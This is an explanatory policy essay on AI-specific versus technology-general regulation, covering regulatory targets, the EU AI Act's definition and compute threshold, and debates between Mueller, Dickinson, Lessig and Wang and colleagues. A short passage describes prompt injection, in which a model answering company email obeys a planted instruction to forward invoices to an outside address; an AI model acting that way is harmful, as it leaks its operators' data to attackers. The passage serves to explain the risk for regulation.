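# AI-Specific and Technology-General Governance: Effects on Cyber Security, Chips and Related Security Fields

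## AI-specific and technology-general rules: terms and background

Artificial intelligence is subject to both AI-specific and technology-general rules. An AI-specific rule is a law, standard or programme that applies because something is an AI system, an AI model or a chip used for AI. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A technology-general rule applies to a harm, an activity or a broad class of products, whether or not AI is involved. Fraud law, for example, predates chatbots but covers fraud committed through them, just as it covers fraud by letter or telephone.

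Technology-general rules rest on a principle that lawyers call technology neutrality, which holds that law should regulate uses and effects without naming or favouring a particular technology. It is disputed whether AI warrants an exception. AI-specific and technology-general rules are both in force, and they draw on the same money and specialists. A government that prioritises AI therefore also affects older security work, such as repairing software, securing chip supplies, replacing encryption and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

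### A difference of degree

Many rules are partly general and partly AI-specific. Some US states, for example, require employers to audit their automated hiring tools for bias. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that the text of such a law is AI-specific, while the norm behind it, the long-standing ban on discrimination, is general. Similarly, a criminal ban on sexual images of children is general until a legislature adds a clause on AI-generated images, after which the statute names AI even though most of it is unchanged.

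Laws written for AI can also be neutral within their own field. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition mentions no technique, and *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls it, with some surprise, technology neutral. Sometimes a law's definition and its duties do not match. A New York bill, A6453-B, defines AI broadly enough to take in software that only makes predictions. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that its provisions on the theft of model weights clearly aim at generative systems. (Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run the model.)

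A rough test of whether a rule is AI-specific is to imagine the same facts without AI and ask whether the rule would still apply. Fraud law would still apply, but Senate Bill 53 would not. The hiring case is mixed, because the ban on discrimination would remain while the duty to audit would disappear.

In the United States, the answer may affect which state laws Congress overrides. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states enforce "laws of general applicability", including fraud laws, against AI developers and users. A failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had a similar exception, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Newer drafts in both the House and the Senate would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year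 preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that adds a duty of care for AI firms.

The line between AI-specific and generally applicable laws is not yet clear. In some areas of law, "general applicability" refers to laws that apply to a field without deliberately targeting it, according to Lawfare. On that reading, the hiring-audit laws would probably be preempted. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, thinks courts will likely take some years to settle on a clear meaning. AI-specific statutes can also fail without action by Congress. Colorado passed one in 2024 for "high-risk" systems. By June 2026, a court had blocked its enforcement and state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but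 Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule's regulatory target is the thing it applies to. Suppose a man uses a commercial chatbot to write messages in the style of a bank, and a retired teacher sends him her savings. A small firm sells the chatbot, which it built on a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A large developer trained that model on advanced chips. Rules could apply at seven points along this chain.

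The first is the harm. Fraud law applies to the man whatever tool he uses. The second is the use. A ban on using AI to impersonate a bank would apply once he sends the message, even if the teacher never pays. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions in a similar way. Of the 127 they found, 90 forbid a use, 13 an outcome and 24 a capability, meaning something a system can do however people use it. An authority can test for a capability before release, but it can enforce the other two kinds of prohibition only after somebody has broken them.

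A rule can also apply to the product. Just Security notes that US state law has long held manufacturers liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, so the teacher might sue over a chatbot that wrote bank scams on request. In pending cases over suicide and violence, AI developers argue that a chatbot is a service and that product liability law does not cover it. The White House framework would limit such lawsuits further by barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models.

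Some rules apply to companies. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority now tells them to file reports when the suspicion arises from generative AI or deepfakes. Senate Bill 53 identifies large developers by their revenue, but it addresses catastrophic risk, so it would not cover the theft of one person's pension.

The last three targets are technical. A rule on the AI system might require the chatbot to identify itself as a machine. That could warn a customer who talks to the chatbot directly, but not one who receives text the man has pasted into an email. A rule on the general-purpose model usually depends on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the hardware that supplies it. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations of training compute. South Korea's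 threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and it adds two further conditions. Such rules make developers assess and test their largest models, which may make scams harder to produce in general, but a single fraud would not trigger them. A rule on the chip, such as an export licence, determines who may buy the hardware. If the developer bought its chips lawfully, the rule does not affect this case.

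Rules that apply closer to the chip and further from the harm tend to act earlier and on fewer, larger firms, but they have less to do with the particular fraud. Wang and colleagues make this complaint about compute, which is easy to measure but often a poor proxy for harm. Rules closer to the harm can miss important firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that putting every safety requirement on the firms that adapt a model burdens the small ones and may miss the companies with the most influence over the technology.

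Rules with the same target can be AI-specific or technology-general. For example, a legislature can ban impersonation by AI or impersonation by any means, and it can require a license for a chip because AI developers want it or because it exceeds a certain speed.

### The digital ecosystem

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over ordinary networks to a data centre. Servers with ordinary operating systems pass it to the model, a very large file of weights loaded onto chips, and the answer returns the same way. Almost all of this technology also has uses outside AI. The networks carry hospital records and football broadcasts, the data centres process payrolls, and the graphics chips that now train models were first made for video games.

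In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) uses the term "digital ecosystem" for the devices, networks, data and software on which AI and all other computing depend. He concludes that "AI governance" is just digital governance under another name. His description can be useful even to readers who reject that conclusion, because it shows where an AI-specific rule needs support from technology-general rules.

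An AI-specific rule might order developers to keep their model weights secure, but a thief can steal the weights without attacking the model itself. A vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could use, may be enough if it is in the server's operating system. The people who write the patch, the change that repairs the flaw, may work for another company or for no one, and the rule puts no duty on them. In the United States, much of the public effort against such flaws falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian cyber security agency, whose work covers water utilities as much as AI firms. General security also has limits, because a chatbot on a fully patched server can still write convincing bank scams.

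### How governments mix the two kinds of rule

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published the best count of how governments combine these approaches. It covers nineteen countries, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, plus the EU. They call these twenty jurisdictions "AI middle-powers". None is home to a frontier developer, so the count excludes the United States and China.

The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They usually recorded each section of a document once, even if it touched several areas. If a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area, they recorded that absence too. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents ("instruments"), and confirmed 205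 absences.

They called an instrument horizontal if it was specifically about AI, whatever the field, and sectoral if it governed one field of activity and included provisions on AI. Twenty-five of the 101 instruments are sectoral, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions, about a quarter in both cases. The sectoral instruments come from ten jurisdictions. Financial services have the most sectoral provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Cyber security has five, all from France.

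That quarter covers only the middle of the scale, old regimes with new AI clauses, so the true share of technology-general law in AI governance must be much larger. The study counted a provision in technology-neutral language only if its instrument named a harm particular to general-purpose AI, such as voice cloning, and expressly extended its duties to AI-generated material or conduct. An ordinary fraud statute does neither, so it does not appear. The study also leaves out defence and national security, a real gap for anyone interested in security policy. Because the unit is a section of text, the numbers show where governments have written a lot, which may not be where they have imposed strong duties, and only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding.

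Of the 144 public bodies that the instruments name, 31 were created for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that were later given an AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work covers AI without a formal mandate. Only four of the 31 new bodies have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. So bodies that were not created for AI usually apply even the AI-specific rules.

This kind of borrowing is quick because a financial supervisor already has a register of firms and a working reporting channel. India's computer emergency team added AI-assisted attacks to the events that firms must report within six hours. But a borrowed duty still applies to the events it was written for. In the teacher's case, the bank reports a suspicious transfer, and people who could have the model changed may never learn that it wrote the scam. South Korea has a related gap, because its AI statute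 has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only such channel in the study runs through voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

### Displacement, carry-over and relabelling

Making AI a priority can affect older security fields in three ways. Displacement occurs when a security field loses money, staff or attention to AI. Carry-over occurs when attention to AI brings money, staff or political support to a general security field. Relabelling means presenting existing security work as AI work without changing its content.

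A hypothetical ministry shows how the three differ. In its first year it spends 100 million on security, including 60 million on software repair. Then AI becomes the minister's priority. The table gives different versions of the ministry's second-year spending, in millions.

| | Software repair | Other security | AI security | Total | Repair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60% |
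| Displacement | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 40% |
| Carry-over | 66 | 30 | 54 | 150 | 44% |
| Relabelling, published accounts | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 40% |
| Relabelling, actual work | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60% |

Under displacement, the ministry takes 20 million from software repair and spends it on AI. Under carry-over, parliament votes an extra 50 million out of concern about AI, and the ministry gives 6 million of it to software repair because AI tools are finding more flaws. In the carry-over case, repair's share of the total falls from 60 to 44 per cent even though its budget grows by a tenth, so a critic citing the share and a minister citing the amount could disagree while both using correct figures.

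Under relabelling, the ministry moves 20 million of patching spending to the AI heading, but the same engineers go on fixing the same software. The published accounts are identical to those under displacement, so only someone who knows what the engineers did that year can tell the two apart.

Budget figures can also mislead in other ways. If the number of flaws rises by half in the carry-over year, the ministry spends about a quarter less on each flaw, despite the bigger budget. If the finance ministry had already decided to cut software repair by 20 million to reduce a deficit, AI did not displace that spending, even if the AI budget grew in the same year. The ministry might also give software repair its extra 6 million but lose its best analysts to a new AI institute, in which case the field has carry-over in money and displacement in staff.

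## Arguments for and against regulating AI as such

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, almost double the number of the year before, and enacted nearly 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). The bills cover problems as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, and Curl and Rozenshtein think the single label "AI legislation" makes these laws harder to understand. Opponents of AI-specific rules go further. They think AI is the wrong regulatory target and that general laws on fraud, injury and security would do better.

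### The case for general law

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject deserved no more separate study than "the law of the horse". Ordinary rules on sales, licensing and injury cover people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), he gave two further reasons. Many predictions about new technologies turn out wrong, so lawyers waste effort when they fit the law to those predictions. The law on existing technologies was also unsettled, so he wanted lawyers to clarify it first and then apply it to cyberspace as they would to cars or houses. Jisc, a British digital agency for universities, raised the same doubt about the EU's proposed AI Act in *Law of the (AI) Horse?* (2023).

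Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends this view in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that a website showing a fake countdown timer already breaks the law, because fraud covers deception in pictures as well as words, and consumer statutes do not require proof that the seller meant to deceive. For machines whose workings nobody can explain, he points to *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness if an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, and the defendant must then prove otherwise. After Toyota cars accelerated on their own, a court let the litigation proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug. Courts have therefore already faced the problem of opacity, which many people give as the reason AI needs its own law. Dickinson accepts that someone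 hurt by an AI system when nobody was at fault may recover nothing, and suggests private insurance for such losses.

He also thinks special statutes do damage. They raise compliance costs by adding new duties to existing ones, and they often treat the same conduct differently depending on the technology. They also reopen settled principles to lobbying, which large technology firms are well organised to do. One of his examples is Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It protects online companies, but not offline ones, from some liability for what other people do. Brookings' *Governing the AI Transition* draws a more mixed lesson from the same Act: lawmakers in the middle of a technological change tend to define the future by what they know today, but without any rules companies act in their own interest.

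*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that people litigate harms from AI under older statutes rather than AI-specific law, which supports Dickinson. But the typical case was a dispute between companies over intellectual property or consumer protection. Courts often dismissed claims on procedural grounds before considering the harm, for example because the plaintiff lacked standing or had agreed to arbitration. Several kinds of harm that appear in catalogues of AI incidents rarely reached the courts. Fraud law may cover the retired teacher who sent her savings to a scammer, but a court may never hear her case.

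That gap is not by itself a reason for AI-specific law, because an arbitration clause can block a claim under a new AI statute just as it can under an old consumer statute. A public enforcer or an easier route to court would help her, and a legislature could provide either without mentioning AI.

### Mueller's argument from the digital ecosystem

Easterbrook and Dickinson accept that there is a new technology and say old law can handle it. Mueller denies that "AI" is a useful name for something to govern. His argument runs roughly as follows:

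1. What people call AI is a varied set of applications of computing, all of which run on the digital ecosystem.

2. These applications are not a recent break. Scientists knew in the 1940s that computers could in principle automate control and imitate intelligence, and AI has advanced as every part of that ecosystem improved.

3. The policy problems that people blame on AI arose earlier, with the internet and other computing.

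4. No clear line therefore separates governing AI from governing the digital ecosystem, and a government that tries to control AI ends up having to control most of computing.

The historical claim is the easiest to support. Search engines, spam filters and targeted advertising used machine learning at large scale long before chatbots, and people were already complaining about bias, privacy and manipulation. In a later paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller uses three short case studies to argue that large machine-learning applications have raised the same concerns since the rise of the internet.

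Mueller's conclusion depends more on his examples of AI policy. To limit the compute available for training, a government has to control who makes and sells semiconductors, which are also used in all other digital devices. If developers can rent computing power, the government has to regulate cloud providers as well, even though most of their customers may have nothing to do with AI. Mueller thinks such proposals would regulate the whole digital economy for the sake of AI, which is only one part of it. He argues that some would not work, and that others would give extraordinary power to whoever ran them, harming free expression and competition.

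His most extreme case is a moratorium on advanced AI, which would require every government and computer firm to comply. He thinks the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the EU are unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to let rivals inspect their best hardware and software. Each would gain by defecting, and the others could not force a large power to comply even if they caught it. A successful moratorium would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide".

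The Internet Governance Project, which publishes Mueller's work, quotes this passage in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) to argue against a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and had promised research on the systems a credible pause would need. The Project doubts that a lack of research is the obstacle. It once tried to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyber attacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but could not get rival states to commit to it.

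This is a strong argument against a global pause, but many AI-specific rules require much less. A legislature can require chatbots to identify themselves as machines, or large developers to report serious incidents, without licensing chips or inspecting data centres. Mueller is right that such rules depend on general ones, but that does not mean they amount to governing all of computing.

AI depends on general computing, but it also has failures of its own. Suppose a company lets a model answer its routine email. An attacker sends a message with an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the model does so. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even if the server is fully patched, the network is secure and the chips are genuine.

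Mueller could rightly reply that databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker types a command into a box meant for a name and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, but that fix does not carry over directly to a language model, which reads both as one stream of text. Someone has to change the model or limit what it may do, and a rule that covers only servers and networks would not make anyone responsible for doing so.

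### Why models make a poor target

Wang and colleagues reach some of Mueller's conclusions but keep AI as a category. They distinguish systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications, from general-purpose models. Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions, so one law on fairness and explanation can sensibly cover hiring, credit and housing. General-purpose models can do those jobs too, but they also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. The stories may be unsuitable for a child's age, the contracts may contain invented citations, and the code may have security flaws.

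A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out these details and rely on technical properties, such as the model's size or the compute used to train it. Such rules therefore end up, in the paper's words, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A compute threshold can miss a small model that produces misinformation and cover a large one that simulates the climate. The threshold also goes out of date, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute and can improve a model considerably after training.

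Testing a model before release has a related weakness. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends partly on users, the products other firms build and the organisations that adopt them, none of which the developer can foresee.

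Wang and colleagues give an example of a badly chosen target from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA, which scientists join together in a laboratory. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes, a method called mutagenesis. This gave them crops with commercially useful traits that fell outside the rules, though Wang and colleagues say the risks to food safety and the environment may be as large or larger. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls this "perverse innovation". An AI developer could do something similar by training just below a compute threshold and adding capability afterwards.

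Instead, the paper recommends looking at the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from intention to harm. For a biological weapon, someone has to form an idea, turn it into data such as a genome, make a live organism from that data, grow and test it, and release it. At each step, a regulator would ask what makes progress difficult, which existing rules depend on that difficulty, and whether AI reduces it. A model may spare an attacker months of reading, which weakens any safeguard that relies on keeping methods obscure. It does not supply a laboratory, so controls on equipment and materials may still hold, though they would weaken if a model could suggest a route that uses only uncontrolled materials.

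This approach is more useful than a general preference for old law or new law because it helps a regulator decide where to look. But it requires someone to understand the whole chain, including what the newest models can do. A health ministry or trade regulator may have no way to find that out unless an AI-specific rule requires developers to disclose it.

### The case for AI-specific rules

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that behaviour is regulated not only by law but also by social norms, market prices and what he called architecture, the way the physical world or software makes some actions easy and others hard. For example, a shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, but websites in the 1990s could not detect this, so the same ban on selling pornography to children protected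 them less online. Easterbrook had said that a specialised subject should teach something about law as a whole. Lessig replied that cyberspace did so by showing how much ordinary law relies on physical facts that nobody had to legislate.

A gang that wanted to defraud thousands of people in ten languages once needed many fluent writers, and hiring them cost money and created witnesses. If an AI model does the writing, that practical limit on fraud disappears, even though fraud law hasn't changed. This justifies some response, but not necessarily a law about AI models. For example, banks could delay unusual transfers.

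Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) criticize Easterbrook's view more directly in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*. They argue that it suited earlier, simpler systems, and that AI is different because people cannot fully explain it, it can change after release, and it is now used in hospitals, banks and courts. They divide the risks into three types. Functional risks are problems in the system itself, such as bias and security flaws. Structural risks include job losses and the concentration of power. Relational risks arise when developers know much more than users and regulators.

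Much of this list would also apply to earlier technologies. Factories displaced workers, and telephone companies became monopolies. The functional risks are a better reason for AI-specific rules, because fixing them may require testing the model itself.

Currie and colleagues also stress the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than law. They cite ChatGPT, which spread through schools, law firms and clinics within months of its release in late 2022. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy, and the EU hurried to adapt its AI Act. But the example partly supports Easterbrook, because it shows that an AI-specific law can fall behind AI faster than a general one. The Italian regulator acted under general data protection law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the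 EU adopted it in June 2024.

A better argument in the same paper concerns products that move between fields. A customer service chatbot may be harmless until people start using it for mental health advice. The same software then poses a medical risk, and the regulator with medical expertise may not know the product exists.

Some AI capabilities and concerns do not belong to any one sector. A model that can find flaws in software matters to every industry that uses software, but a banking supervisor would have no reason to test for that ability. Similarly, no ministry is responsible for the concern that people might lose control of an AI system. If governments regulate only by sector, no regulator covers them.

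Sector rules may also leave defects in the underlying model uncorrected. When a thousand products use the same model, a defect in it appears in all of them. A health regulator might make hospitals add a filter and a financial regulator might make banks add another, while the model stays unchanged. Fast Company Middle East describes how this could weaken a developer's incentive to make its model safe. If the developer knows that the maker of a clinical notes application has to meet a safety standard, it may do less safety work itself and leave the rest to that customer. The finished product could then be no safer, even though the regulated firm has done more work.

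That could happen, but not necessarily in every case. Customers who face liability might equally demand safer models, and developers that want their business would have to respond. Which effect is larger probably depends on bargaining power. Wang and colleagues note that a few developers supply most of the market, which suggests that a small software company cannot demand much. For this reason, they too want developers to bear some responsibility for what happens downstream.

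Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a different reason to single out general-purpose systems. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that these systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that overseeing them more closely would encourage developers to build specialised systems, which he thinks serve most uses in business, science and medicine. As in the crop example, rules that name a technology push people towards its substitutes, so a legislator needs to know whether the substitutes are safer. Mutagenesis may not have been safer, but a model that only reads X-rays probably is safer than one that can also write malware.

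The case for acting early is strongest for catastrophes. Fraud law works after the fact, by letting victims sue or the state punish the culprit, but neither remedy would help much after a pandemic. Wang and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear safety, which governments regulate in advance rather than relying on negligence law after a meltdown. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if general rules are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the costs.

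### AI as a normal technology

How often those conditions hold depends on what kind of technology AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it resembles electricity or the internet. They think its effects may be enormous but will arrive over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and that this leaves time to adapt. They favour resilience, meaning better defences throughout society, over trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them.

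Their point about misuse closely fits the teacher's case. A persuasive email from a bank can look identical to one from someone pretending to be the bank, and a model asked to write one often lacks the context to distinguish them. The email provider can see that the same sender has written to 50,000 strangers, and the bank can see an unusual transfer. So the best defences against this kind of fraud are often general ones that apply whether or not AI wrote the email.

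Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI adoption has already been fast, partly because individual doctors, lawyers and programmers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They also objected to setting some dangers aside as speculative, because a government that waits for firm evidence of a catastrophe may get that evidence too late to act.

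The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would limit many harms, but not one that begins inside the company developing the AI. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic worried about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer can use a new model for its own research before any customer has bought it, so email filters and banking law would do nothing about this danger.

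### From a new risk to a new law

Even if AI creates a new kind of risk, a new AI law may not be the best remedy. A few examples suggest that whether a harm is new does not determine which remedy is best.

| | A general remedy | An AI-specific remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old harm: bank scams | Banks delay unusual transfers | Developers train models to refuse to impersonate banks |
| New failure: prompt injection | Companies limit what any automated program may do without approval | Developers test models against hidden instructions |

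All four remedies are reasonable, and a government could adopt several. The general remedy for prompt injection is attractive because it also limits the damage from ordinary bugs and dishonest staff. Its weakness is that people buy AI agents because the agents can act without approval.

Sexual deepfakes of real people are a harder case. Many legislatures punish people who make or share them, or order websites to take them down. Wang and colleagues suggest that governments might also require image generators to block them, because anyone can produce them instantly and cheaply and victims struggle to get them removed. This requirement would be an AI-specific remedy for an old kind of abuse, but users have so far found ways around the filters.

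Bert-Jaap Koops showed in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that people use "technology neutrality" for several aims, including equal treatment of online and offline conduct, fairness between technologies, and laws that last. These aims can conflict. For example, a rule that every financial adviser must pass an exam in person names no technology, but it excludes chatbots. Chris Reed doubted in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that neutrality was always achievable or desirable.

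Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) lists the problems that a new technology can cause for law. The technology may enable conduct that needs its own rule. It may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make the rule cover too much or too little, or make it obsolete. Only new conduct clearly calls for a new rule. A court decision can settle uncertainty, and an amendment can fix a definition that covers too little.

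Matthijs Maas takes a middle position in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021). He thinks some policymakers focus too much on individual AI applications, and others too much on AI's effects on existing fields of law. He would add a third perspective, in which policymakers ask how, when and why an application changes what people and institutions do. For the bank scam, the relevant change is that convincing lies have become easy to produce. Answering these questions helps identify the change the remedy has to address, but does not settle whether the remedy should be general.

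AI progress in 2026 weakens one of Mueller's earlier claims. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) called the idea of general intelligence in machines fundamentally flawed and said that the myth of an all-powerful AI diverts resources from the immediate risks of specific applications. But the same model can now draft a contract and find serious flaws in software, so regulators have to deal with very general capability whatever they call it. This progress does less to weaken the paper's claim that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions, because better performance on intellectual tasks does not settle that question.

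Faster progress also leaves less time for Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience strategy to work and makes fixed compute thresholds outdated sooner. But it does not make rival states trust each other more, so Mueller's objection to a global pause is about as strong as before. The Internet Governance Project's use of recent evidence is less convincing. In June 2026 it noted that humanity had survived the three years since the first prominent call for a pause and that US unemployment was only 4.3 per cent, but someone who feared a catastrophe in ten years' time would have expected both.

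A US executive order of the same month is meant to avoid the weakness of compute thresholds by directing federal agencies to develop classified tests that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and it is AI-specific because it selects models by their capabilities. The Internet Governance Project accepts that Claude's ability to find software vulnerabilities is a real security risk, but points out that the risk affects everyone who uses software, not just the government.

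## The EU AI Act and Europe's general rules for digital products

The EU modelled its AI Act on its safety laws for toys, lifts and medical devices, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Most other systems face light duties or none. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, presented the design as technology-neutral, saying it would leave the choice of technique to engineers. By December 2026 the Act also contained a threshold measured in arithmetical operations, a list of AI techniques and a ban on one kind of image generator.

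### A definition that names no technique

Article 3(1) requires an AI system to work with some autonomy and allows it to adapt after release. Much ordinary software would fit that description, so the definition depends heavily on the further requirement that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.

An insulin pump contains an AI system if it sets doses using a model trained on thousands of patients' records to predict blood sugar. A pump that calculates doses from blood sugar readings with a fixed formula probably does not contain one, because engineers wrote all its rules in advance, although a mistake in the formula could hurt the patient just as badly.

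Many products fall between the two. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and call for assessing each system by its characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

The 2021 draft was less neutral on this point, because it defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. Member states and much of the industry wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning, so that firms would know whether the law covered them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that a broad definition violated technology neutrality, since only uninterpretable machine learning raised new concerns. But a law limited to machine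 learning would have treated two hiring tools differently because of how programmers had built them, even if both rejected the same applicants. The negotiators dropped the list of techniques and kept the definition broad.

### The models that the draft had not foreseen

The rest of the draft regulated systems according to their intended purpose. That works for software with one use, such as marking exams, but a developer may sell the same language model to a school, a law firm and a games company. After ChatGPT's release, the negotiators therefore created a separate category for general-purpose models.

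France, Germany and Italy opposed a two-tier system for these models because, they said, the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made much the same objection. They were right that the tiers departed from technology neutrality, but the final Act includes them.

In the lower tier, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give instructions to the firms that build on it, summarise its training data and follow EU copyright law. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

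Article 55(1) has applied to the upper tier since 2 August 2025. Providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, which requires a good deal of ordinary computer security.

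### What the compute threshold measures

Article 51(2) sets the 10^25 threshold for training compute, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Each operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes roughly four more to work out how to correct each parameter, which gives six in total. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

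6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This is 20 per cent above the threshold. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same model, trained for less time | 100 billion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
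| A sparse model with 1 trillion parameters | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| A small model trained on virology papers | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No |

The second model would probably be almost as capable as the first. The third has ten times as many parameters but uses only a twentieth of them for each token, so it needs half the compute. The fourth could be the most worrying for biosecurity, yet it reaches less than 1 per cent of the threshold because the formula counts tokens regardless of their content.

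The estimate of training compute also leaves out most of what happens after training, such as whether the developer lets the model search the web and run code, or gives it more time to reason before it answers. It doesn't reflect whether anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, or how many people use the model.

These gaps support Wang and colleagues' complaint about compute. But the Act only presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the training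 data and the number of users.

The 10^25 threshold mostly determines who has to act first. If a model is above it, the developer has to argue that the stricter rules shouldn't apply. Otherwise, the Commission has to notice the model and make the case that they should, which it can do only if it has people looking at smaller models.

Another difficulty is that the threshold is fixed. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises with each new generation. As computing gets cheaper, the 10^25 threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the Commission's online text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

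### Neutrality, durability and the standards bodies

A 2025 analysis of nine policy documents on the AI Act, from EU institutions, industry and civil society, found that they largely treated technological neutrality and durability as the same thing. Industry groups stressed room for new products, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people's rights. The analysis concluded that neutrality and durability conflicted over general-purpose models, where departing from neutrality helped the Act last because a law that covered only intended uses would have been badly out of date. On this view, a provision helps a law last if it lets the law cover more as technology changes, whether or not it names a technology.

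This analysis is convincing about the Act's scope, but it is weaker evidence about how long the Act will last, because it relied on texts and most of the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. A provision can also cover a technology but measure it badly, as with the virology model.

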